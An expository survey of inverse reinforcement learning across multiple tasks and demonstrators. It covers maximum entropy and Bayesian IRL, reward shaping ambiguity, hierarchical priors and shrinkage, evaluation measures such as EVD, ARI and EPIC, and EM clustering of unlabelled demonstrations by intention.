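# Multi-task, meta and lifelong inverse reinforcement learning

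## Inferring one reward from one demonstrator (before 2011)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. IRL methods represent the goal as a reward function, which scores each state or action, and assume that the demonstrator (a person, an animal or a program) is trying to score highly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Multi-task, meta and lifelong IRL infer many rewards together, so that what a learner picks up from one task or person makes the next reward easier to infer. These branches developed from about 2011, after a decade in which most work assumed that a single reward explained all the recorded behaviour.

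Inferring a reward was originally a practical way to avoid specifying it by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights, so demonstrating was easier. Copying the recorded path would not work because the traffic is different each time, but a planner with the right reward can work out what to do in traffic that no demonstration covered.

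### The decision process and the inverse problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics P(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions, without rewards. A task consists of one reward function to infer and the demonstrations that belong to it.

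Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem for this model: given everything except the reward, and given optimal behaviour, find the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator takes action a₁ in state s. That choice is optimal exactly when the next state is worth at least as much, on average, after a₁ as after any other action a:

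Σ P(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and each sum runs over next states. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every such inequality, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They addressed it with a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

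Most early work, and much later work, assumes a linear reward, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ is a list of k measurable features, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit a car, and θ holds one weight for each. The value of a policy π is then θ·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever θ is, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose totals come within ε of the expert's. This guarantees performance within ε of the expert's for weights of bounded size, but the algorithm may never find the true θ. That is good enough for copying one driver on one road, but not for transferring the reward to another road or driver.

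### Soft-optimal behaviour and the maximum entropy likelihood

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a single odd action can leave no sensible reward that satisfies all the inequalities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with probabilities. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ|θ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

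where φ(τ) adds up the features along the trajectory and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The name comes from the derivation: of all the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals, this one adds no further preference.

With random dynamics the 2008 formula is only an approximation. The version in general use now, which Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, trace to Ziebart's work of 2010, defines the policy one step at a time:

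π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ log Σ exp Q(s′,a′) ]

The sums run over actions a′, and the expectation E over next states s′. This is the soft-optimal policy: better actions get higher probability, but the best one does not get all of it. The log of the sum of exponentials acts as a smooth maximum. Maximum entropy IRL picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely, that is, the θ that maximises

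L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a|s), summed over every recorded state and action.

To maximize L(θ), the algorithm repeatedly computes the soft-optimal policy for the current θ and its expected feature totals, then moves θ in the direction of the demonstrated totals minus the expected ones. At the maximum, the two totals are equal. Each step requires solving a planning problem, which takes most of the computing time.

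Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 version on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map of over 300,000 road segments. For trips held out of the training data, the fitted model's most likely route between the start and end points shared 78.8% of its distance with the real route. The figure was 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best of the other IRL models.

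Bayesian IRL differs mainly in returning a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best answer. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start from a prior over reward functions and update it on the demonstrations. Their likelihood for an action is proportional to exp(α Q*(s,a)), where Q* assumes optimal behaviour after that action and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. This likelihood can give routes different probabilities from the maximum entropy path model. If three routes are equally good and two share their first turn, the maximum entropy model gives each a third, while the Bayesian likelihood splits evenly at the first turn and gives 25% to each of the two that share it and 50% to the other. The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with a random walk through the space of rewards.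 This was slow, and faster samplers, such as the one in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), came much later. From the start, however, the prior gave researchers a way to include outside knowledge.

### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Take any function F that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[F(s′)] − F(s)

Behaviour stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.9, moves always succeed, and F is 10 in a doorway and 0 everywhere else. Under r′, the reward for stepping into the doorway is 9 higher than before, and the reward for stepping out is 10 lower. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. In general, every Q(s,a) falls by F(s), which is the same for all actions available in s, and the choice of action depends only on differences between their Q-values.

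This is the shaping ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that such changes preserve optimal policies, and that any other added term may change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in one environment if and only if they differ by a term of this kind, so no number of demonstrations from that environment can distinguish them.

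The leftover term contains an expectation under the old dynamics, so it can do harm when the dynamics change. Suppose ice in front of the doorway makes an attempt to step in succeed only half the time and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The reward r′ still adds 9 for each attempt, but the later loss now averages only 4.5. A planner using r′ would therefore gain a net bonus of 4.5 each time it tried the door, which the demonstrator never cared about. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points to a case where shaping is safe: if the reward also depends on the state actually reached, so that the added term is γF(s′) − F(s) with no averaging, shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Reward transfer, meaning planning with an inferred reward under new dynamics, therefore depends on which equivalent reward the algorithm returns.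 *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists extra environments and extra experts among the proposed remedies, which work only under certain conditions.

A small number of demonstrations also adds statistical uncertainty. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses between left and right, where left is worth d more, so it goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If three demonstrations all go left, their likelihood is 0.39 for d = 1 and 0.98 for d = 5. The likelihood keeps rising with d, so the data cannot distinguish a strong preference from an absolute one. Even with twenty demonstrations, fifteen of them to the left, the estimate of d is 1.1 with a standard error of about 0.5.

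Abbeel and Ng proved that (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for their algorithm to come within ε of the expert with probability 1−δ, where k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. This number grows with k. For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of 1 on returns that can reach 10, it is about 12,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough in practice, but few applications offer close to that many. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospital records, which contain few trajectories per clinician because each clinician treats a limited number of patients.

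### Why pooling fails

A single reward fitted to several people's pooled demonstrations can fail to describe any of them, although pooling is the obvious remedy when each person supplies little data. Suppose Ann and Ben each walk through a park ten times, and at a fork Ann always takes the left path and Ben always takes the right. If one reward is fitted to all twenty walks and p is the probability of going left, the likelihood is p¹⁰(1−p)¹⁰, which peaks at one half. The two paths therefore get equal reward, and the model predicts that Ann and Ben each go left half the time. A thousand more walks from each, with the same choices, would give the same result.

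The fitted model can predict paths less accurately than a coin toss between left and right. Suppose the demonstrations are split evenly between the left and right paths, and none take a third path in the middle. If the only feature is sideways position, coded as −1 for left, 0 for middle and +1 for right, its demonstrated average is 0. The fitted weight is then also 0, and the model assigns a third of all walks to the middle path, which nobody took.

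Fitting Ann and Ben separately gets the fork right. But if both also tend to step around mud, and care about it equally, each fit estimates that shared preference from ten walks instead of twenty, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. With fifty people and one walk each, fitting separately means estimating the same dislike of mud fifty times, each time with a standard error about seven times as large as pooling the walks would give.

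In the Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues pooled data from 25 taxi drivers to fit what they called the drivers' "collective utility function". The model took each trip's destination as an input and used one set of weights for all the drivers. This is sensible if taxi drivers want much the same things from a road, but the published averages do not show how much the drivers differed. Later methods fall between fitting one reward to everyone and fitting a separate reward to each demonstrator, for instance by giving all the rewards a shared prior or by grouping the demonstrations before fitting.

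### Settings and measures

The information a method can share across tasks depends on the data it receives. In the labelled setting, each walk is marked as Ann's or Ben's, and the learner infers one reward for each person. In an unlabelled mixture, the learner gets twenty anonymous walks and must infer both the rewards and each walk's intention, meaning the unobserved reward that produced it. Tasks may also arrive in sequence, so that the learner gets Ben's walks after it has finished with Ann's and may no longer have hers. In the remaining setting, demonstrations from several environments share one reward, and the aim is to reduce ambiguity about that reward. Mandyam and colleagues also distinguish methods by purpose. They use "multi-task IRL" for inferring the rewards of the tasks at hand, and "meta-IRL" for using a set of training tasks to get better at inferring the reward of a new task,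 often from a handful of demonstrations.

Papers score the results in three main ways. Expected value difference asks how much true reward one loses by acting on the inferred reward r̂ instead of the true reward r:

EVD = V(π_r; r) − V(π_r̂; r)

Here π_r is the best policy for r, π_r̂ is the best policy for r̂, and V(π; r) is the value of a policy under the true reward. A score of zero is perfect. Some papers use soft-optimal policies instead of optimal ones, and the score is in the units of the reward, so scores from different papers can seldom be compared directly. A wrong reward can also get a low score. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that the user ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and scores perfectly, but if the environment changes so that A is out of reach, it goes to C, the worst option.

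For unlabelled mixtures, researchers also compare the inferred grouping of demonstrations with the true one. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, usually divided by the average entropy of the two, and runs from 0 to 1. It flatters methods that produce too many groups, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized Mutual Information Is a Biased Measure for Classification and Community Detection*, showed. Put each of the twenty park walks in a group of its own, which is no grouping at all, and NMI is still 0.38. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs of demonstrations on which the two groupings agree about "together" or "apart", and corrects for luck. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) gives the formula:

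ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

RI is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, and E[RI] is its average over random groupings. On ARI, the twenty singletons score 0, a perfect match scores 1, and a grouping worse than chance scores below 0. Pair-counting measures such as ARI can also mislead when group sizes vary widely, according to *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024).

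The third measure, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly, with no planning. Gleave and colleagues first convert each reward to a standard form that cancels shaping:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

The capitals S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. They then compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and define the distance as √(1−ρ)/√2. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. They also prove that a small distance limits the loss from acting on the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, provided the chosen transitions cover those that the policies produce.

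Two later papers found limits to EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) pointed out that the standard form involves transitions that may never occur in the environment, where a learned reward can be badly wrong. *STARC* (2023) proved that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that none guarantees, for every pair of rewards, a loss at most proportional to the distance when loss is measured relative to the range of achievable returns.

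EVD and EPIC require the true reward, and NMI and ARI require the true grouping. Researchers know these in simulations. With taxi drivers or clinicians, they mostly have to do what Ziebart and colleagues did and check how well the fitted reward predicts held-out behaviour.

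## A shared prior over rewards (from 2011)

Hierarchical models were already a standard statistical compromise between pooling people's data and fitting each person separately. They treat each person's parameters as draws from a population distribution, and estimate that distribution and the individual parameters together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) brought this idea to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They credited Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes with using such a model in 2009 for preferences between fixed options. Demonstrations are harder to interpret than such choices because each action also affects which options come next.

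The same two researchers had just published a single-task model in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011). They put one prior on the reward and another on how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, then inferred both from the recorded behaviour. The model required every demonstration to come from the same reward.

### A prior over priors

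The multitask model has three levels. The top level is a hyperprior η, a distribution over possible populations. Each population φ is a joint distribution over rewards and policies. For each task m, the model draws a reward ρₘ and a policy πₘ from φ, and the policy produces the demonstration dₘ. The learner receives only the demonstrations, labelled by task, and uses Bayes' theorem to compute a posterior over the population and over every task's reward and policy.

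The learner transfers information between tasks only through φ. Ann's walks change its beliefs about walkers in general, which changes what it expects of Ben. If φ were fixed in advance, the posterior would split into one factor per task, and the learner would learn nothing about Ben from Ann's walks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf kept a distribution over populations, so the learner stays unsure about the population when it has seen only a few tasks. Empirical Bayes, an alternative that takes less computation, picks the single population that best fits the data.

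The mathematics is the same whether the tasks are one expert's different goals or the different preferences of several experts who nominally share a goal.

### Softmax or near-optimality

The model still needs a link between a reward and the behaviour it produces, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf offered two. One is a softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(c Q*(s,a)), as in Bayesian IRL.

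The inverse temperature c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. Each task has its own c, drawn from a gamma distribution whose parameters are shared across tasks. The rewards, one for each state, are non-negative and sum to one. They are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior for such lists. Without the fixed sum, doubling every reward and halving c would give exactly the same policy, so the demonstrations alone could not distinguish larger rewards from a more reliable demonstrator.

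The simplest way to compute the posterior is to draw many complete guesses (a population, plus a reward and a c for every task), weight each guess by the probability it assigns to all the recorded actions, and average. A guess gets much weight only if it suits every task, so most guesses contribute little to the average. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which moves from one guess to another and tends to spend more time on guesses that fit well.

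They called the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify". It requires the researcher to assume that, in every state, the odds of choosing a worse action fall exponentially with the value lost by choosing it. Their alternative needs only a prior on ε, the most that the demonstrator's policy loses, from any starting state, compared with the best policy. They considered this more natural to specify. Someone who studies taxi drivers, for instance, may have a fair idea of how much time a driver wastes overall, but no idea how the odds of a wrong turn depend on the time it wastes.

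The near-optimality version works in the opposite direction, from policy to reward:

1. Infer a posterior over policies from the recorded actions, without any reward.
2. For a sampled policy π and a tolerance ε, keep only the rewards under which π loses less than ε.
3. Spread belief over those rewards in proportion to a base measure λ, such as equal weight for each candidate.
4. Average over the prior on ε and over the sampled policies.

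Suppose the actions identify a single policy, and that policy loses 0, 0.5 and 2 under three equally weighted candidate rewards. A reward qualifies if the policy's loss under it is at most ε, which has an exponential prior with rate 1. With probability 0.39, ε is below 0.5 and only the first reward qualifies. With probability 0.47, ε is between 0.5 and 2, and the first two rewards are equally probable. With probability 0.14, all three qualify and are equally probable. Averaging over ε gives the rewards posterior probabilities of 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05. When there are several tasks, the learner draws a list of candidate rewards and treats the population as an unknown set of weights on that list.

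The near-optimality version has the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. A reward that is equal in every state makes all behavior optimal, so it fits the demonstrations at any tolerance, however purposeful the demonstrator looks. The softmax likelihood would penalize this reward when the demonstrator looks purposeful, because a constant reward predicts random actions. In the near-optimality version, only the prior can make such rewards improbable.

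### The sampling bound and the experiments

For the near-optimality version, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound on the error that comes from using K sampled policies instead of the full posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function, at the worst state, is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1−γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the error bound is 0.70, on values that can reach 20. Halving the bound takes somewhat more than four times as many samples. The paper's Theorem 1 holds for one task or several, but only when the set of candidate rewards is finite, so it does not apply directly to the usual case of a continuous range of rewards. It bounds only the error of the computation, and does not cover how many demonstrations the learner needs or what happens when the prior is wrong.

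The experiments were small simulations. In the chain task, an agent moves along a short row of states with a small reward at one end and a larger one at the other. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The more tasks there were, the more the softmax version outperformed a learner that only imitated the demonstrator. In a separate single-task test with longer demonstrations, the near-optimality version consistently beat the imitator, while the softmax version with simple sampling improved slowly.

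They then tried randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, the hierarchical softmax model lost less reward than their earlier single-reward model, and its advantage grew as they added tasks. The single-reward model slowly got worse because each new task was further evidence against its assumption that all demonstrators had the same reward. These tests suited the hierarchical model because, as it assumes, the rewards came from a hierarchy of Dirichlet distributions and the demonstrators followed softmax policies. The results show that the inference works when these assumptions hold.

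### Typical and unusual demonstrators

A shared prior pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the unknown is how strongly a walker avoids mud. Earlier walkers' weights have mean 2 and variance 0.25. A newcomer takes one walk, which gives a noisy estimate of 0 with variance 1. If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is the average of 2 and 0, each weighted by one over its variance:

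(2/0.25 + 0/1) / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 8/5 = 1.6

The newcomer showed no dislike of mud, yet the model estimates their dislike at four fifths of the average. More data weakens the pull toward the average. After 36 such walks that average 0, the estimate from the newcomer's data alone has variance 1/36, and the posterior mean falls to 0.2.

How accurate the estimate of 1.6 is depends on the newcomer. For someone whose true weight is 2, the population mean, shrinkage cuts the mean squared error of a one-walk estimate from 1 to 0.04. For someone who does not mind mud, it raises the error from 1 to 2.6. Shrinkage reduces the error for anyone whose true weight is within 1.22 of the mean, which is about 98.6% of people if weights are normally distributed. Averaged over everyone, the error is 0.2, compared with 1 for fitting each person separately and 0.25 for giving everyone the population mean. A method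 can therefore have a low average error and still make the estimates worse for the few people who differ most from the mean.

This is hard to see from the posterior. After one walk its standard deviation is 0.45, so a true weight of 0 lies about 3.6 standard deviations from the estimate. Under a normal prior with these settings, such a person is almost impossible. Priors with heavier tails would help, as would priors with several centres, such as the Dirichlet process mixtures that researchers use when they do not know the number of groups.

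In practice the population variance is unknown too. One way to estimate it is to subtract the variance due to noise from the variance of the separate estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 1.25 and noise accounts for 1, the estimated population variance is 0.25. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used this method on ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people, each with a stable identifier, rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A shared reward model scored the replies. For each rater, Raj fitted a line predicting the rater's scores from the model's, then shrank its slope and offset towards the population's.

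The typical prediction error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrunken ones, so most of the improvement came from fitting people individually. Shrinkage beat the separate fit for 77.3% of raters. Raj also scored predictions of which reply each rater would prefer. Compared with a common line, shrinkage reduced the average loss by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero, and a minority of raters with unusual baselines accounted for the gain. Strong shrinkage is also riskiest for the people whom pooling fits worst.

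### A penalty instead of a posterior

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged the 2011 inference intractable even for moderately sized environments. They kept the shared prior and dropped the posterior. Their method runs maximum entropy IRL on every task at once, and for each task i maximises

Σ log P(τ|θᵢ) − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

The sum runs over the task's demonstrations, and θ̄ is the mean of all the tasks' current weights, which the algorithm recomputes as it goes. (The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, but the published gradient has the minus sign shown here.) Each update moves θᵢ towards matching the demonstrated feature totals, as in the single-task algorithm, and then slightly back towards the mean. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1/λ, so the walkers' variance of 0.25 corresponds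 to λ = 4. The penalty adds almost no computation to ordinary maximum entropy IRL, but the method returns one reward per task with no measure of uncertainty, and the researcher has to choose λ.

The test was a 9×9 gridworld of walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, in which a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Silver is valuable and gold is neutral under reward A, the reverse is true under B, and both are valuable under A+B. Dirt, grass and lava each have the same value under all three rewards. Gleave and Habryka gave the learner 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third, the target. They did not tell it what each square contained, so it had to learn a separate reward for each square.

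The regularised method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations of the target, and in the best run after one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations in its best run, and some of its runs still earned negative reward after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations worked when the target was A+B, because good behaviour for A or B is also good for A+B. It never earned a positive reward when the target was A or B alone. Every method failed on A and B when it had no demonstrations of the target.

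The one-shot result depends on favourable conditions. The three rewards are closely related, and because the learner attaches rewards to squares, what it learns would be useless on a different map. The result also depends on λ, the strength of the penalty. Gleave and Habryka tried three values and used the best, 0.1, for the headline comparison. At 0.01 and 1, the results varied widely between runs when demonstrations were few. All three values gave near-optimal behaviour by about 20 demonstrations.

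They also tried to extend the idea to neural-network rewards. Penalising distance between network parameters makes less sense, because a small change in one parameter may alter the reward greatly while a large change in another has no effect. So they used a learned starting point for the parameters as the prior, an approach that soon became its own line of work. The algorithm picks a task, trains the reward network on it for a few steps, and moves the shared starting point part of the way towards the trained parameters. They trained the network with adversarial IRL, in which a reward network learns to tell demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while the policy learns to score well on that reward.

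The trial used a car in a valley with a flag on each of two hills, one worth 100 points and the other worth -100. When the good flag was always on the same side within a task, ordinary adversarial IRL already succeeded from very few demonstrations, so the shared starting point had nothing to improve. When the good flag changed sides between episodes, ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably solve the task even with 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, since a good starting point cannot help a learner that makes no progress from it. Gleave and Habryka attributed both failures to adversarial IRL's difficulty with experts who behave in two distinct ways.

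### Shared priors in 2025 and 2026

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) build directly on the near-optimality prior in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They use demonstrations by several overlapping groups to infer each agent's own reward and how much weight it puts on the others' rewards. As in the 2011 work, one of their methods infers policies first and then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. In random three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024, compared with 0.040 for a method with a softmax-type likelihood, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

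The comparison does not settle the old argument in favour of near-optimality, because the winning method still relied on the softmax: it measured the distance between each agent's policy and a softmax response to the others. When Villin and Dimitrakakis instead measured how much an agent could gain by changing its policy, which is closer to the 2011 definition, the error was 0.392. With demonstrations from only one group, the softmax-type likelihood did much better, with an error of 0.059 against 0.352. They also fixed their reward priors in advance, so the method has no hyperprior for carrying what is learned about one agent over to the next.

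The penalised form is now also used in reward models fitted to people's choices between two outputs. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, writes each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on the deviation's size. It recommends this especially when each user supplies only a few comparisons. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the same split on choices between chatbot replies. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy on held-out choices by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with five comparisons each, fitting a deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared part alone.

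The method could find personal differences when they were large. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, one shared direction predicted 52% of choices correctly, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues therefore concluded that their setup could recover no personal differences from the real data, though weaker differences, or differences of another form, might exist. One of their two datasets was PRISM, where Raj found a clear benefit from individual fits. The findings are compatible because Raj's correction stretches and shifts each rater's scale, which cannot change which of two replies scores higher if the slope is positive. His accuracy on choices was the same with and without the correction. PRISM raters clearly differ in how they use the scale, but there is much weaker evidence that they differ predictably in which reply they prefer.

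Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf hoped their model would help analyse what motivates the subjects of behavioural experiments. Behavioural researchers use hierarchical priors, but often on quantities other than the reward. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits group-level and individual parameters to choices between options that resemble slot machines, where the chooser has to learn the payoffs by trying each option. *The Periaqueductal Gray Selectively Supports Reversal Learning During a Flexible Discrimination Task*, a study of mice that learned when to lick, uses group-level priors to stabilise the estimates for each animal. The researchers fitted six mice that had faced a change of rule separately from six that had not, because a common prior would have inflated the estimated learning rates of the mice that had not. This is another case of the problem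 of atypical demonstrators, which the experimenters could solve by hand because they knew which animals belonged together.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) went further and used the same reward function for all participants. Its model lets the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. The study tested 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The model predicted 64.7% of held-out actions in the crossing task and 71.8% in the highway task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. Measures of planning depth also correlated with participants' reported anxiety and impulsivity. A hierarchical reward model that assumed everyone planned equally far ahead would have to attribute differences in planning depth to differences in reward.

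## Sorting unlabelled demonstrations by intention (from 2011)

A shared prior helps only when the learner knows which demonstrations belong to which task. The mouse researchers knew which animals had faced a change of rule, but a camera in a train station doesn't record why people came. Some buy a ticket and go to a platform, and others wait where an arriving passenger will see them. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used this example to introduce the problem of inferring several rewards from unlabelled demonstrations. Much of the earlier work on learning from several experts had assumed that the experts shared one reward and differed only in how reliably they pursued it.

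Their version of the problem assumes that at most K intentions produced the N demonstrations, with each demonstration coming from a single intention. The researcher chooses K, although methods that infer it followed a year later. After sorting the demonstrations, the learner observes a new demonstrator for a while and must then act well according to that person's reward.

### Maximum likelihood IRL

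To sort demonstrations by probability, the learner needs an IRL method that assigns a probability to each one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wrote a simple one, maximum likelihood IRL. The reward is linear in the features, and the policy is again a softmax, with a fixed inverse temperature β. The difference lies in the Q-values:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ]

In maximum entropy IRL, the value of the next state is the log of a sum of exponentials. Here it is an average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the demonstrator would take each action, so a demonstrator who makes mistakes also expects to keep making them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set β to 0.5 and computed Q with 100 rounds of updating. They left open whether the updates would converge if they went on forever. Gradient ascent then finds the θ that maximises

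L(θ) = Σ wᵢ log P(τᵢ|θ)

where log P(τᵢ|θ) is the sum of log π(a|s) over the actions in demonstration i, and wᵢ says how much that demonstration counts.

On a 5×5 grid with puddles in the middle, the method received a single path that took a shortest route to the goal and avoided the puddles. It inferred a dislike of puddles because the path is more probable if puddles are worth less than dry ground. There are many shortest routes, though, so the walker might have missed the puddles by luck. Under the fitted reward, the path had a probability of 0.17.

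They also compared seven methods on a 16×16 grid with a single expert, where each move had a 30% chance of going astray. With 30 or more demonstrations, maximum likelihood IRL earned more reward than the other six. Maximum entropy IRL lagged behind, which they attributed to the short demonstrations of at most 60 steps.

### Expectation-maximisation

Let ρₖ be the share of demonstrations that come from intention k. The log-likelihood of the whole unlabelled set is

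Σᵢ log Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ)

The sum inside the logarithm means the rewards must be fitted jointly. If the labels were known, that sum would disappear, and the problem would split into one ordinary IRL problem per intention. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for missing data, alternates between estimating the labels and fitting the rewards.

The E-step computes the responsibility of each intention for each demonstration, which is the probability that the demonstration came from it under the current rewards:

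zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ|θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(τᵢ|θⱼ)

The dynamics also affect a path's probability, but they contribute the same factor under every intention, so they cancel. Suppose two intentions are equally common and a demonstration has five actions, each with probability 0.8 under the first intention and 0.4 under the second. The odds in favour of the first intention are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, so its responsibility is 32/33, about 0.97. If only a tenth of demonstrations came from the first intention, the odds would fall to 32 to 9 and the responsibility to 0.78.

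The M-step replaces each unknown label with these probabilities and maximises the expected log-likelihood:

Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log ρₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log P(τᵢ|θₖ)

The first part contains only the shares, and its maximum is at ρₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ / N, the average responsibility. The second part splits into a separate maximum likelihood IRL problem for each intention, with weights wᵢ = zᵢₖ. A demonstration with a responsibility of 0.97 for one intention counts almost fully towards that intention's reward and hardly at all towards the other.

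Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood. With the addition of a term that does not depend on the new parameters, the expected log-likelihood is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the current guess. Raising the bound from there therefore raises the true log-likelihood by at least as much.

To act for a new demonstrator, the learner runs one more E-step on what it has seen of that person and plans with a merged reward:

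r′(s,a) = Σₖ P(θₖ|τ_new) rₖ(s,a)

This works because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so its expected value over the possible intentions equals its value under the averaged reward. Suppose one group of drivers loses 10 points for leaving the road and the other loses nothing. If a new driver has a 30% chance of belonging to the first group, the averaged reward deducts 3 points for leaving the road.

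The shaping ambiguity does no harm here as long as the environment stays the same, because an average of shaped rewards is a shaped version of the average. The scale of the rewards is a bigger worry. Since β is fixed, the method infers larger reward weights from more consistent behaviour, so a group of very consistent drivers can dominate the merged reward even if they care no more about the outcome than anyone else.

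### Puddles and highway driving

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues returned to the puddle grid for the first test of the full algorithm. They supplied twelve demonstrations, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set K to 5, although there were only two intentions. After ten rounds, the five clusters contained only two distinct policies. The algorithm assigned the clear-cut demonstrations correctly and spread the ambiguous ones over several clusters. One ambiguous demonstration came from the expert who ignored puddles but was also consistent with avoiding them. After the first round, the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the expert who avoided them.

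The second test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. A human drove in four styles: "Safe" meant avoiding both collisions and leaving the road, "Student" meant avoiding only collisions, "Demolition" meant hitting every car but staying on the road, and "Nasty" meant hitting every car without regard to staying on the road. With K set to 6, the learner had to act for a new driver of the Student type. Clustering worked much better than pooling all the driving under one reward, and better than learning from the new driver alone.

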